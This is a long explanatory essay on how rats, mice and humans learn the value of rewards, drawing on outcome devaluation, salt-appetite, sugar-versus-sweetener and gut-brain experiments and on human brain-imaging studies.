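A rat that presses a lever for pellets might know that pressing brings pellets, or past pellets might only have strengthened its tendency to press. It behaves the same way in both cases as long as it wants the pellets. Outcome devaluation tests which explanation is right by making the animal stop wanting the food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then made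 some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free food, until the rats no longer wanted the food that had been paired with illness. Finally, they gave the rats the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.

The last step, testing without pellets, matters because a rat that still got pellets could learn afresh that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, it had only what it had learned before. The value it had stored for pressing came from a time when the pellets were good, and nothing had happened at the lever since then to lower it, so a rat that relied on this value would press as much as ever. Rats that had gone off the food they worked for pressed less than the others, so they must have combined their knowledge that pressing brings this food with their knowledge that the food is now disgusting. Psychologists call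 such behaviour goal-directed, and they call it a habit when a rat goes on pressing for food it no longer wants.

In Iguchi (2017), *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats trained for 2, 8 or 16 days ate as much as they wanted of the food they had worked for, and then had three minutes with a lever that gave nothing. Eating their fill reduced pressing only in the rats trained for 8 days. This is more complicated than the usual account, in which actions start out goal-directed and become habits with practice. The same animal may therefore work for food one week and press out of habit the next, and we can't tell which from the number of presses.

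Devaluation rules out the idea that rats only repeat what has been rewarded, but it is weaker evidence that they value the pellets themselves. The illness makes the taste unpleasant, so a rat that pressed the lever only for pleasant tastes, or for the signal those tastes trigger, would stop too.

When an animal's bodily needs change, it may have to experience a reward in the new state before it adjusts how much it works for it. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, or the reverse, and then made them thirsty instead. The rats favored the action that had produced sugar water only if they had first been given a chance to drink it while thirsty. Similarly, rats that had learned to press for food when hungry kept pressing at first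 when they were full, and slowed down only after eating the food while full. Researchers call this incentive learning, and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* demonstrates it in mice.

A thirsty rat therefore seems to judge a drink by its memory of tasting it, not by working out what the drink would be worth now. The memory has to come from a time when the rat was thirsty. This evidence suggests that rats learn the value of an outcome by tasting it, but the salt experiment appears to contradict this.

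### The salt experiment

Laboratory rats normally get plenty of salt and never experience a shortage. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this to test what happens when an animal meets a familiar cue in a bodily state it has never been in. (This is Mike Robinson, and the co-author of the addiction review is Terry Robinson.)

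Researchers fitted 12 rats with a tube that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of one wall with a particular sound before each squirt of salt solution, which was about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. None of the levers did anything when a rat touched it. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

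One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day they showed the rats the levers again without any liquid, so the rats had still only ever tasted the salt solution as disgusting. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it, and within seconds grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most started toward the lever when it came out, even from a distance, though one went to its place in the wall beforehand.

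The rats became keener only on the salt lever, not on the sugar lever or the lever that predicted nothing, although they already liked the sugar lever so much that there was little room for an increase. More than 80 per cent of the rats also licked their lips just before the salt lever withdrew, as if tasting something pleasant. When the researchers gave them the salt solution again later that day, the rats showed far more signs of liking it than before and less than half the usual disgust. In a retest five days later, with the rats' salt balance restored, the salt lever had lost most of its attraction.

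In the example from Millidge and colleagues, an animal that relied on a stored average would have stayed away from the lever. If the salt solution has a reward of −1 and prediction errors update the lever's value with a learning rate of 0.1, that value is −0.995 after 50 pairings. Ten test presentations without salt raise it only to about −0.35. With more of them, the rat might eventually stop minding the lever, but the value can't rise above 0, so the lever would never become attractive. A separate average for the salt-starved state doesn't help, because the rats had never been in that state and would have no rewards to average.

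### How could the lever change at once?

The equation in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* gives one description of the change:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is what the rat has learned to expect from the cue, and κ is the present state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −1 and nothing comes later. If salt shortage raises κ to 10, its natural logarithm is 2.3, and adding this to −1 makes the cue worth 1.3. Multiplying −1 by 10 instead would only make the cue more repulsive.

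The equation produces the right behaviour only if κ grows for the salt lever and not for the lever that predicts nothing, so something in the brain must already connect the first lever with salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the rats remembered the taste itself, separately from any memory of how good or bad it was, and that the brain worked out its value afresh when the lever appeared.

One way to do this would be to apply the reward function to an imagined outcome. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses a reward that depends on how far the body is from balance. In the simplest version, if a rat is 10 units short of salt and a drink supplies 4, the distance falls to 6 and the reward is 4. If the rat is in balance, the same drink takes it 4 units too high and the reward is −4. *Modeling the effects of motivation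 on choice and learning* also makes salt's usefulness depend on the body's state. If a rat's brain could apply such a rule to a taste it only expected, the lever would become attractive as soon as the rat was short of salt.

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, doubts that a brain can calculate the reward for a hypothetical drink. The rats interested him because evolution had apparently given them a goal for a situation they had never experienced. He argues that the real reward calculation involves thousands of pain receptors, circulating hormones and several brain regions. An animal can learn a rough model of this calculation from experience, but it is hard to see how the cortex could perform the calculation itself.

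Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit responds to the rat's own predictions. Each time the rat tastes salt, one part of the brain learns which patterns of activity in the cortex usually come just before. Eventually it can detect when the rat expects salt, or is only thinking about it. An older part of the brain, which also monitors the body's salt, then applies a fixed rule, sending reward when the rat expects salt and is short of it. The lever makes the rat think of salt, so when the rat is short of salt, the thought of approaching the lever is rewarded. The rat only has to learn that the lever means salt, because the fixed rule already makes salt rewarding when the body needs it.

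Byrnes's original version would have rewarded a rat for sitting still and thinking about salt. In his corrected version, the rat is rewarded when its expectation of salt increases and penalized when it drops the idea. He also now places the taste predictor in circuits involving the insula, a region of cortex that receives taste signals, rather than in the amygdala. He has since marked the essay as out of date and containing many mistakes, and refers readers to a 2024 replacement, so it is best read as a sketch of how such a circuit might work.

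Both explanations predict that the rats' response to the lever will change at the first encounter, so the main result doesn't distinguish between them, and the result from the thirsty rats is more informative. If a rat could use its reward function to work out how much sugar water would be worth to it when thirsty, it should have gone for the sugar water without needing to taste it first. This seems to me a stronger objection to the explanation based on imagined outcomes than the difficulty of the calculation.

 

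Byrnes's proposal explains these results better, because evolution could have built a circuit for salt but none for sugar water in a thirsty animal. That flexibility also makes the proposal harder to test. Some results with salt are difficult for both explanations. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which salt-starved rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while salt-starved, although in other experiments such rats did press more on a lever they associated with salt. They think the difference depends on whether there is a distinctive cue that the brain can make attractive. A rat deciding whether to perform an action may rely on its memory of how the result tasted, while a rat looking at a cue is drawn to it directly.

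The rats' behaviour with the lever fits this. Nibbling it had never brought salt, and a rat planning sensibly could have stayed where it was and waited for the squirt. Byrnes at first called the behaviour a foresighted plan, but later pointed out that the nibbling was useless.

Dopamine's role is also uncertain. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and a salt shortage together greatly increased a marker of recent activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons are. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left the appetite for salt intact. That study looked at the appetite for salt, not the pull of a cue, so both findings can be right.

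The salt-starved rats had never received a good signal from salt, so they cannot have been trying to repeat one. They were drawn to a lever according to the taste it predicted. This counts against the view that an animal's values are stored averages of past reward, but it leaves a large role for an inborn reward function, since something the rats had not learned made salt good when they needed it.

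## Why do animals come to prefer sugar to a sweetener?

Rats and mice drink artificially sweetened water eagerly, although it supplies almost no energy. If they also have sugar water for a day or two, they come to drink mostly sugar water. They seem to want energy as well as sweetness, because a desire for sweetness alone would not explain why they prefer sugar to an equally sweet drink.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let 43 rats choose between two levers eight times a day. One lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats favoured saccharin from the second day, and 94 per cent preferred it overall.

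The rats chose cocaine over plain water, so they weren't indifferent to it. But when the experimenters raised the dose to six times the original amount, the rats ran around more and still chose saccharin. Eleven other rats had more than tripled their daily cocaine intake over three weeks in which they could take it for six hours a day, and they also switched to saccharin once they could get it. Rats showed the same preference for an equally sweet sugar solution, so saccharin's lack of calories apparently made no difference.

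Cocaine and sweet tastes both raise dopamine in the lower striatum. If rats chose whatever raised it most, a much larger dose of cocaine should have made at least some of them prefer cocaine. Cocaine also has other effects, and it takes about six seconds to act, but delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds did not reverse the preference either. The preference does have limits. In a follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, experimenters required more lever presses for saccharin, up to 16 times as many as for cocaine, to find the point at which rats switched to cocaine. *Sugar addiction*, a review, concludes from other lever-pressing studies that rodents seem less motivated to get sugar than to get cocaine or heroin.

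### The two-bottle test

In a two-bottle test, an animal drinks freely from two spouts while sensors count its licks. Researchers usually report the licks for sugar as a share of all licks. If a mouse licks sugar water 494 times and sucralose water 107 times, its preference for sugar is 494/601, or 82 per cent. A score of 50 per cent means no preference. The two drinks have to taste about equally attractive. Sucralose binds much more strongly to taste receptors than sucrose (table sugar) does, so *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* (Domingos, Sordillo and colleagues, 2013) used over 250 molecules of sucrose for every molecule of sucralose.

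Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, gave nine mice a choice between glucose and acesulfame K, another calorie-free sweetener. The mice had not been deprived of food or water. At first they drank from both bottles at similar rates. Their preference shifted markedly within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they were drinking almost nothing but glucose.

The delay suggests that the mice learned something from the effects of swallowing. To study this kind of learning separately from sweetness, researchers use flavour-nutrient conditioning. An animal might drink cherry-flavoured water on some days while a tube puts glucose into its stomach, and grape-flavoured water on other days while the tube delivers plain water. Later it chooses between cherry and grape. *Parallels and Overlap* (Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman, 2018) reviews studies in which animals came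 to prefer flavours that had accompanied carbohydrate or fat. Animals can learn this without being hungry, according to *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021).

The temporal-difference equation can describe this change in preference. Suppose a sweet taste has a reward of 1 in both drinks, and sugar produces a further reward of 0.5 when it reaches the gut. A new mouse expects 1 from each bottle. If it learns at a rate of 0.5 and doesn't discount later reward, its estimate for sugar rises to 1.25 after one drink and 1.375 after two, and approaches 1.5. Its estimate for the sweetener stays at 1, because the sweetener gives the reward the mouse expected. Alternatively, sweetness may be only an early estimate of nutrition, in which case the sweetener should lose value with experience.

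The preference score cannot distinguish these possibilities. If a mouse goes from 300 licks at each bottle to 900 for sugar and 300 for sweetener, its preference for sugar rises from 50 to 75 per cent. It also rises to 75 per cent if the mouse still licks sugar 300 times but licks sweetener only 100 times. Researchers have to look at the number of licks for each drink, or compare each drink with water, to see which has changed.

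### Sugar without sweetness

Studies of animals that cannot taste sweetness give clearer evidence of what happens after swallowing. Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* describes a 2008 study by Ivan de Araujo and colleagues at Duke University, who used mice genetically altered so that they could not taste sweetness. At first these mice did not prefer sugar water to plain water. For six days the researchers alternated between giving them sugar water and plain water, so that the mice could experience the effects of each. The mice then drank significantly more of the sugar water. When the researchers repeated the procedure with sucralose, the altered mice did not come to prefer it, although normal mice drank more sucralose than water.

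The researchers also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In the altered mice, it rose when they drank sugar but not when they drank sucralose. All the animals had gone without food and water beforehand, which may have increased the effect.

Domingos and colleagues did a stricter version with mice that could not taste sweetness. For four days, the mice alternated daily between drinking sugar on one side of a box and sucralose on the other. On the fifth day, both bottles contained only water. Two control groups still made 70 and 79 per cent of their licks on the side where they had found sugar. There was no sugar to detect, so they must have remembered the location from the sugar's past effects.

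Energy may not be what matters, although these results led researchers to describe the animals as sensing calories. *Dietary sugars*, a review, reports that mice without sweet taste learned to prefer glucose in 24-hour tests but did not learn to prefer fructose, which also supplies energy. Tan and colleagues tried a modified form of glucose that the body cannot use as fuel. Five normal mice came to prefer it to acesulfame K, much as others had come to prefer glucose. The mice apparently responded to a molecule with the right shape, whether or not it supplied energy. Some earlier work had suggested instead that the body's tissues must use glucose before it can raise dopamine in the striatum.

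Researchers have also reported conflicting results on how normal mice respond to sweeteners. In the 2008 experiment, sucralose raised dopamine in normal mice as much as sugar did. Domingos and colleagues, who included de Araujo, found that sucralose raised it by only 8 per cent, too little to distinguish from no change, while sugar raised it by 118 per cent. The 2008 experiment sampled the nucleus accumbens in particular, and the results may differ because some parts of the striatum respond mainly to taste and others to nutrients. If the 2008 measurements are right for the nucleus accumbens, though, the amount of dopamine released there cannot explain why normal mice come to prefer sugar.

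### Adding dopamine to a sweetener

When a mouse drinks sugar, it gets a sweet taste, a signal from the gut, a rise in blood glucose and a release of dopamine within a short time. A correlation between dopamine and preference therefore can't show which of these the preference depends on. The most direct test is to give the mouse a sweetener, which contains no glucose, and supply the missing dopamine activity artificially. If the preference depends on glucose, the mouse should still choose the sugar, but if it follows the reward signal, the sweetener should become more attractive.

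In an earlier experiment, Domingos and colleagues altered mice so that a laser could activate their dopamine neurons. The mice preferred sugar to sucralose alone, but preferred sucralose when drinking it also switched on the laser. They still preferred sugar to plain water paired with the laser, so neither sweetness nor dopamine stimulation was enough on its own to make them choose a drink over sugar.

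A different group got a similar result, although it modelled its equipment on the earlier experiment and shared an author with the 2013 study. In *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food*, Dore, Krotenko and colleagues (2020) gave mice 20 minutes to choose between sugar water and sucralose paired with laser stimulation. Well-fed mice chose the sucralose. After six to eight hours without food, they shifted towards sugar. This shift disappeared when the researchers put nesfatin-1, a molecule that reduces eating, into the mice's brains. The researchers used only mice that had already responded to the laser, so the results may not apply to all mice.

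The effect of fasting shows that a given amount of artificial stimulation isn't always worth the same amount of sugar to a mouse. This is compatible with preference following dopamine, because hunger may increase the amount of dopamine that sugar releases. But the result would be hard to explain if mice had come to prefer the stimulation to everything else available, whatever they needed.

Domingos and colleagues then looked for cells that signal the presence of sugar to dopamine neurons. They studied neurons in the hypothalamus that produce melanin-concentrating hormone (MCH). These neurons become more active when glucose rises, and they connect to dopamine neurons. In one experiment, every five licks of sucralose turned on a laser for one second, which activated the MCH neurons. In another, the researchers killed the MCH neurons with a toxin. They also gave normal mice haloperidol, a drug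 that blocks dopamine's effects. The table gives the average number of licks in their ten-minute tests.

| Treatment | Mice per group | Licks for sugar | Licks for sucralose | Preference for sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser with sucralose, MCH neurons insensitive to light | 4 | 494 | 107 | 82% |
| Laser with sucralose, MCH neurons sensitive to light | 4 | 139 | 555 | 20% |
| Toxin, MCH neurons resistant to it | 8 | 287 | 63 | 82% |
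| Toxin, MCH neurons destroyed | 8 | 99 | 149 | 40% |
| Inactive injection | 12 | 272 | 72 | 79% |
| Haloperidol | 12 | 104 | 100 | 51% |

These are large effects in small groups. Mice without MCH neurons still preferred both sugar and sucralose to water, so they were still attracted to sweetness, but they had lost the extra attraction to sugar. Their blood glucose rose normally after they drank sugar, so the sugar was reaching the blood but no longer had its usual effect on their choices.

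Activating the MCH neurons had no effect on preference when the drink was plain water, so the mice can't have been licking just to have these neurons stimulated. Mice will, however, drink water to activate their dopamine neurons. Stimulating the MCH neurons during sucralose drinking raised dopamine by 69 per cent, significantly more than the same number of laser pulses did without a drink. The brain seems to combine information about taste and nutrients somewhere before dopamine is released.

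The 69 per cent rise was smaller than the 118 per cent rise that sugar produced, yet mice strongly preferred sucralose paired with stimulation to sugar. The comparison is rough because the rises were measured in different mice in separate sessions, but it suggests that the total amount of dopamine doesn't determine the choice. The timing of the release, or the way it combines with taste, might matter more.

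### Does preference depend on dopamine?

The haloperidol result suggests that mice need dopamine to prefer sugar to sucralose. The drug reduced licks for sugar by more than half but did not reduce licks for sucralose, so it cannot simply have made the mice too sluggish to drink. Cannon and Palmiter found that mice with no dopamine still prefer sweet drinks to water. The two results are compatible if mice can be attracted to sweetness without dopamine but need it for the added attraction of nutrients.

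Other researchers doubt that dopamine changes preferences in this way. *Putting desire on a budget*, a review of dopamine and energy use, cites work by John Salamone and colleagues in which altering dopamine changed how much effort animals would make for the food they preferred, but not which food they preferred when it was freely available. Drinking from either of two nearby bottles takes the same small effort, so on this view haloperidol should not have changed the preference. *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons*, a 2026 study, found that mice preferred sucrose to saccharin even after researchers had removed one of the channels that affect how dopamine neurons fire. These neurons could still release dopamine, so the finding doesn't contradict the haloperidol result, but it shows that the preference can persist after some changes to dopamine neurons.

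The experiments' results may also differ because of timing. A drug or a genetic change can alter dopamine for minutes or for an animal's whole life, whichever bottle the animal drinks from. A laser triggered by licks adds dopamine to one drink only. An animal that learns from the difference between two bottles would notice the laser's effect but might learn little from a general increase in dopamine.

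Steinberg and colleagues found that rats did not come to prefer a flavour of sugar water they had drunk with dopamine stimulation. This also seems to conflict with the stimulation result, but in the sucralose experiments the laser was still on during the test, so a mouse could lick the sucralose spout to get more stimulation, much as Olds's rats pressed a pedal. To test whether the sucralose itself had become more attractive, researchers would have to switch off the laser and see how long the preference lasted.

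### From the gut to the brain

If mice that cannot taste sugar learn to prefer it, a signal about sugar must reach the brain by some route other than taste. Tan and colleagues found that drinking sugar activated cells in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a part of the brainstem that receives information from the internal organs. The sweetener acesulfame K did not activate them substantially. The cells also responded in four mice when the researchers put glucose directly into the intestine. These responses disappeared when the researchers cut both vagus nerves, which run between the brain and many internal organs.

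The researchers then stopped the brainstem cells of six mice from sending signals. These mice still preferred both glucose and acesulfame K to water, but they no longer developed a preference for glucose over the sweetener. Destroying MCH neurons had a similar effect.

To learn how the gut detects sugar, the researchers watched individual vagal neurons while glucose passed through the intestine. A ten-second pulse of glucose activated 205 of 4,803 neurons. Most of these neurons did not respond to fructose, which enters the gut wall by a different route. Glucose enters through a protein called SGLT1, which carries it into cells together with sodium. A drug that blocks SGLT1 greatly reduced the responses of 33 neurons in four mice. SGLT1 also carries a form of glucose that the mice could not burn, which explains why they learned to like that form too.

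Tan and colleagues could also produce the preference without sugar. They offered mice a cherry drink and a less sweet grape drink, or the same flavours with the sweetness reversed, and the mice preferred the sweeter one. They then added to the less sweet drink a drug that activated the sugar-sensing cells in the brainstem. The less sweet flavour's share of drinking rose from 18 to 61 per cent in eight mice whose cells had been altered to respond to the drug, but only from 19 to 21 per cent in eight mice without the alteration. As in the sucralose experiments, the artificial activation continued during the final test, so it is unclear how far the flavour itself had become attractive.

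In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) traced the start of this pathway to neuropod cells, which sit in the lining of the upper intestine and connect to the vagus nerve. Of 26 cells that responded to glucose or sucralose, 14 responded only to glucose, 4 only to sucralose and 8 to both. Blocking SGLT1 stopped the vagus nerve from responding to sugar but not to sucralose. Blocking sweet taste receptors in the gut stopped the nerve from responding to sucralose but not to sugar.

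The neuropod cells also use different chemicals to signal sugar and sucralose. They release glutamate in response to sugar, while the response to sucralose depends on a separate chemical system. When the researchers blocked glutamate in the gut, the early part of the vagal response to sugar fell, but the response to sucralose did not. Using a flexible optical fibre they built for the intestine, they showed that mice need the cells' glutamate signal to prefer sugar to sweetener. Sugar also triggered glutamate release in tissue grown from a human intestine, while sucralose did not, but the tissue came from one donor.

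Buchanan's group found that the vagus nerve responds to sucralose, acesulfame K and saccharin, whereas Tan's group found almost no response to acesulfame K. The two findings may be compatible, because Buchanan's group recorded from the whole nerve, while Tan's group reported that fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons that responded to glucose also responded to acesulfame K. Other neurons could have carried the sweetener signal. If so, the gut does send signals about sweeteners to the brain, but by a route that does not make mice prefer them to sugar.

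### Gut or blood?

An experiment with rats suggests that sugar can also be rewarding once it is in the blood. In *Intravascular Food Reward*, Oliveira-Maia, Roberts and colleagues (2011) offered each rat two water bottles to find out which side it preferred. They then infused glucose into a vein whenever the rat drank from the other side. On alternate days, the rats drank on their preferred side and received an infusion without glucose. In the final test, both bottles contained water and the rats received no infusions.

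Ten rats increased the share of their drinking on the glucose side from 17 to 69 per cent when a 5 per cent glucose solution went into the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver. The same solution in the jugular vein, in the neck, had no effect on ten others. Stronger solutions in the jugular vein did increase drinking on the glucose side, but they raised blood glucose to more than four times its starting level, far above what the rats reached after drinking sugar. The weak solution also increased dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens only when it entered the portal vein. The researchers concluded that a glucose sensor in the abdomen must detect sugar after it is absorbed.

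This doesn't rule out a sensor in the gut lining. Infusing glucose can show that the later route is enough to produce a preference, but not that animals depend on it when they drink. Tan and Buchanan have better evidence of what animals depend on, because they removed the usual preference by interfering with the gut pathway. The brain may use both sources, and one may matter more for quick choices and the other for lasting learning. In 2018 Hsu and colleagues described considerable debate over whether animals learn from sensors in the gut or from nutrients that reach the brain in the blood.

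Studies that cut the vagus nerve can be hard to interpret. Berthoud and colleagues point out that the operation usually removes many kinds of fibres at once, including some that carry commands from the brain to the organs. In rats, even the branch named after the liver mainly serves the pancreas, the upper intestine and the outlet of the stomach. If an animal stops learning after the operation, it may have lost a sugar signal, or its digestion may have changed. Newer methods that silence selected cells give results that are easier to interpret, which is one reason to give more weight to the recent mouse experiments.

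### What are the animals trying to get?

A mouse that always chooses sugar could be trying to get the sugar, the feeling that follows it, or the brain activity it causes. It might also have no such aim, and approach the bottle because drinking from it has had good results before. The mouse's licking would be the same in each case. Artificial stimulation can change which drink an animal prefers without changing the nutrients in the drink but, as with Olds's rats, the stimulation may only have trained the animal to want something new.

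The preference for sugar isn't good evidence that animals aim at a proper diet either. Berthoud and colleagues report strong evidence that animals regulate their intake of salt and protein, but only weak evidence for carbohydrate and almost none for fat. Mice that have plenty of food still learn to prefer glucose, so they can be very good at detecting a nutrient without trying to keep their intake at the right level.

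When both bottles contained water, the mice and rats still went to the place where they had previously received glucose, even though they could neither taste nor absorb any there. Their choice depended on a prediction, not on a reward they were receiving at the time. This is consistent with a learned value function, but also with the animals remembering that one side provides something good and pursuing that thing for its own sake.

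An outcome devaluation test could separate these possibilities. Researchers could make glucose unpleasant after the mice had learned which side provided it, then see whether the mice still went there when both bottles held water. As with the rats and their pellets, though, the test would not show whether a mouse wanted glucose itself or the good effects it expected glucose to have.

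## How do human brains respond to sweeteners?

Researchers can tell a person what is in her drink and ask how much she enjoyed it, which they cannot do with a mouse. But they can rarely put a probe into her brain, so they rely on scanners. Most human evidence on sweeteners comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood, and a little comes from positron emission tomography (PET), which can detect dopamine.

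### What the scanners measure

Functional MRI works because blood that carries oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood that has given it up. When cells in one part of the brain become more active, nearby vessels bring in more oxygenated blood than the cells use, and the signal from that spot rises over several seconds. The rise is evidence of more activity there, but it does not identify which cells are involved or which chemicals they are releasing. The midbrain contains dopamine neurons, but also neurons that inhibit them, and signals arriving from elsewhere use energy too. A stronger blood-oxygen response in the midbrain could therefore accompany more dopamine, the same amount or less. Because the response is slow, it also blends a brief dopamine burst with whatever happens just before and after.

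PET comes closer to measuring dopamine. Researchers inject raclopride, a radioactive substance that attaches to one type of dopamine receptor. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so less raclopride attaches when the brain releases more dopamine. The method detects only fairly large releases. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that stimulant drugs reduce raclopride binding by about 10 to 20 per cent and nicotine by about 5 per cent. Repeat scans of the same person can differ by about 6 per cent anyway.

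Darcey's team scanned 50 adults after an overnight fast and again after they drank a 418-kilocalorie vanilla milkshake. Average binding was 2.9 both times. Binding fell in some people, which suggests that they released dopamine, and rose in others. Those whose binding fell rated the milkshake's pleasantness at 73 out of 100, compared with 48 for those whose binding rose. Across the whole group, however, pleasantness ratings were not significantly correlated with the dopamine response.

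Smaller studies have found a response. One study of seven people reported dopamine release after a favourite meal, and *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study, reported it after a milkshake. Darcey and colleagues suspect some of the earlier positive results arose by chance. Darcey's second scan may also have missed the peak, because a study of ten people who sipped milkshakes in the scanner suggested that release peaks after about 20 minutes, before that scan began. But rodents release dopamine for hours after nutrients reach the gut, and Darcey's team found no sign of an early response when they analysed only the first 30 minutes of the scan. The milkshake in Darcey's study may well have released some dopamine, but too little for PET to detect reliably.

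The most relevant PET study compared glucose and sucralose drinks in 19 adults and, according to Darcey's review, reported no significant overall difference in dopamine. Domingos and colleagues found a large difference in mice. The evidence that sugar releases more dopamine than a sweetener therefore comes mostly from rodents. Human studies that refer to a "dopaminergic" response to sugar usually infer it from blood flow in the brain.

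### Can the brain tell sugar from sweetener?

In 2008 Guido Frank and colleagues scanned 12 women as they tasted solutions of sucrose and sucralose. The women couldn't tell the two apart, but their brains responded differently. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing*, a 2025 review, reports that both solutions activated the main taste pathway, but only sucrose activated midbrain regions that contain dopamine neurons. Sucrose also produced a stronger response in the striatum, the insula and parts of the frontal lobes.

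*Combined compared to dissociated oral and intestinal sucrose stimuli* describes the midbrain result more narrowly, as a relationship between midbrain activity and how pleasant the women found the taste, which appeared only with sucrose. This is a weaker finding than a midbrain that responds to sugar but not to sucralose. It also comes from blood-oxygen measurements in 12 people, so it can't show that sugar released more dopamine.

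Later studies disagree about whether the brain responds differently to sugar and sweeteners. Yeung and Wong (2020), in *How Does Our Brain Process Sugars and Non-Nutritive Sweeteners Differently*, reviewed 20 functional MRI studies with 396 participants in total and found that neither sugar nor sweeteners consistently produced the larger response. The studies had between 5 and 42 participants each, so many could have missed a real difference or found a false one. In Nakamura, Takahashi and Ohkuri (2026), *A low-calorie rebaudioside D–glucose–sodium sweetener*, 28 adults found a mixture of a stevia sweetener, a little glucose and sodium as pleasant as sucrose, and their brains responded similarly to both. The drinks company Suntory took part in that study.

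Taste is one reason for the confusion. Many sweeteners also activate bitter receptors, so people can often recognise them and may then expect to enjoy them less. A difference between two brain scans could therefore come from the sweetener's aftertaste or the person's opinion of diet drinks rather than from calories.

### A sweetener with a sugar label

Mainetto, Westwater and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor*, tried to separate what people taste from what they believe. They asked 99 adults to taste pairs of drinks, drawn from the ordinary and diet versions of one supermarket lemonade, and say whether the two were the same. To find people who could barely tell the versions apart, they invited only those who were right 50 to 60 per cent of the time. They scanned 27 people and had usable data from 21 in the first task and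 23 in the second.

In the first task, a pie chart showed how likely the next sip of lemonade was to contain sugar. Participants then tasted it and guessed which version it was. Their accuracy did not depend on which version they received, but they did better when the chart had favored that version than when it gave even odds. The chart made no significant difference to activity in the midbrain or striatum.

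The second task used definite labels. A picture labelled each drink as sugar, sweetener or water, and 0.9 millilitres flowed into the participant's mouth. The water label was always true, but half of the sugar and sweetener labels were false. Participants rated the sweetener as more pleasant when they thought it was sugar, and the sugar as less pleasant when they thought it was sweetener. False labels shifted the difference between the two drinks' ratings by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Across true and false labels combined, the two drinks' pleasantness ratings did not differ significantly.

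The midbrain also responded more strongly to sweetener when it was labelled as sugar than when it was labelled correctly. The response to sugar did not show a corresponding fall when it was labelled as sweetener. With 23 participants, the study could have missed such a fall, so it is too early to conclude that belief affects only the response to sweeteners. The midbrain effect was centred on the substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine neurons, but Mainetto and colleagues could not rule out a contribution from nearby groups of cells.

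This midbrain response goes in the opposite direction from a reward prediction error. Suppose a person expects a reward of 1.2 from sugar and 1 from sweetener, and the sweetener gives a reward of 1. The error is 0 if the drink is labeled correctly but 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 if it is labeled as sugar, so the sugar label should lower the response. Even if believing the label makes the drink taste better and raises the reward to 1.1, the error is still −0.1. The response could still be a prediction error if participants half-doubted the labels and the sweet taste reassured them that they were getting sugar. Otherwise, it looks more like a measure of how good the drink seemed than of how much it exceeded expectations.

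Only the belief about the liquid changed, not the liquid itself, so the label should have made no difference if sweetness on the tongue alone determined the reward signal. A year-long record of the diet cola drinker's brain might therefore contain some trace of what she knows about the calories, but an observer couldn't interpret that trace without also knowing what she believed was in the can. The record might change if someone told her that her usual cola contained sugar, but it might not change at once if someone secretly filled the can with ordinary cola.

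The effect of belief may still depend on past reward. Mainetto's group suggest that years of drinking sugar have taught people to associate it with nourishment, so the word "sugar" makes a drink more valuable to them. If so, the label changes the response through a learned prediction. Another possible explanation is that people have heard that diet drinks taste worse. The researchers also selected people who could hardly distinguish the lemonades, so labels may matter less to people who can easily taste the difference.

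### What happens after swallowing

Mainetto's participants took tiny sips of both drinks in a mixed order, so signals from the gut could not have tracked which label went with which sip. In *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025) instead gave people enough to affect the body and did not tell them what it was. On separate days, 75 young adults drank 300 millilitres of cherry-flavoured water containing 75 grams of sucrose, an equally sweet amount of sucralose, or no sweetener. The team measured blood flow in the hypothalamus because of its role in hunger. They magnetically tagged blood before it entered the brain and measured how much reached each area. This method measures blood flow more directly than ordinary functional MRI, but it doesn't measure dopamine either.

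People were hungrier after sucralose than after sucrose, but no hungrier than after water. This suggests that sucrose reduced hunger and sucralose, like water, did not. The experiment gives no reason to think that sucralose caused hunger.

The brain measurements are harder to interpret because blood flow in the lateral hypothalamus did not match how hungry people were. It was higher after sucralose than after sucrose or water, yet sucralose did not make people hungrier than water did. It was almost the same after sucrose and water, even though hunger differed between those two drinks. In the medial hypothalamus, blood flow fell further in people whose blood glucose rose more after sucrose, and an early fall went with less hunger. Sucralose produced no such pattern, so the body distinguished the drinks even though nobody had told the participants which was which.

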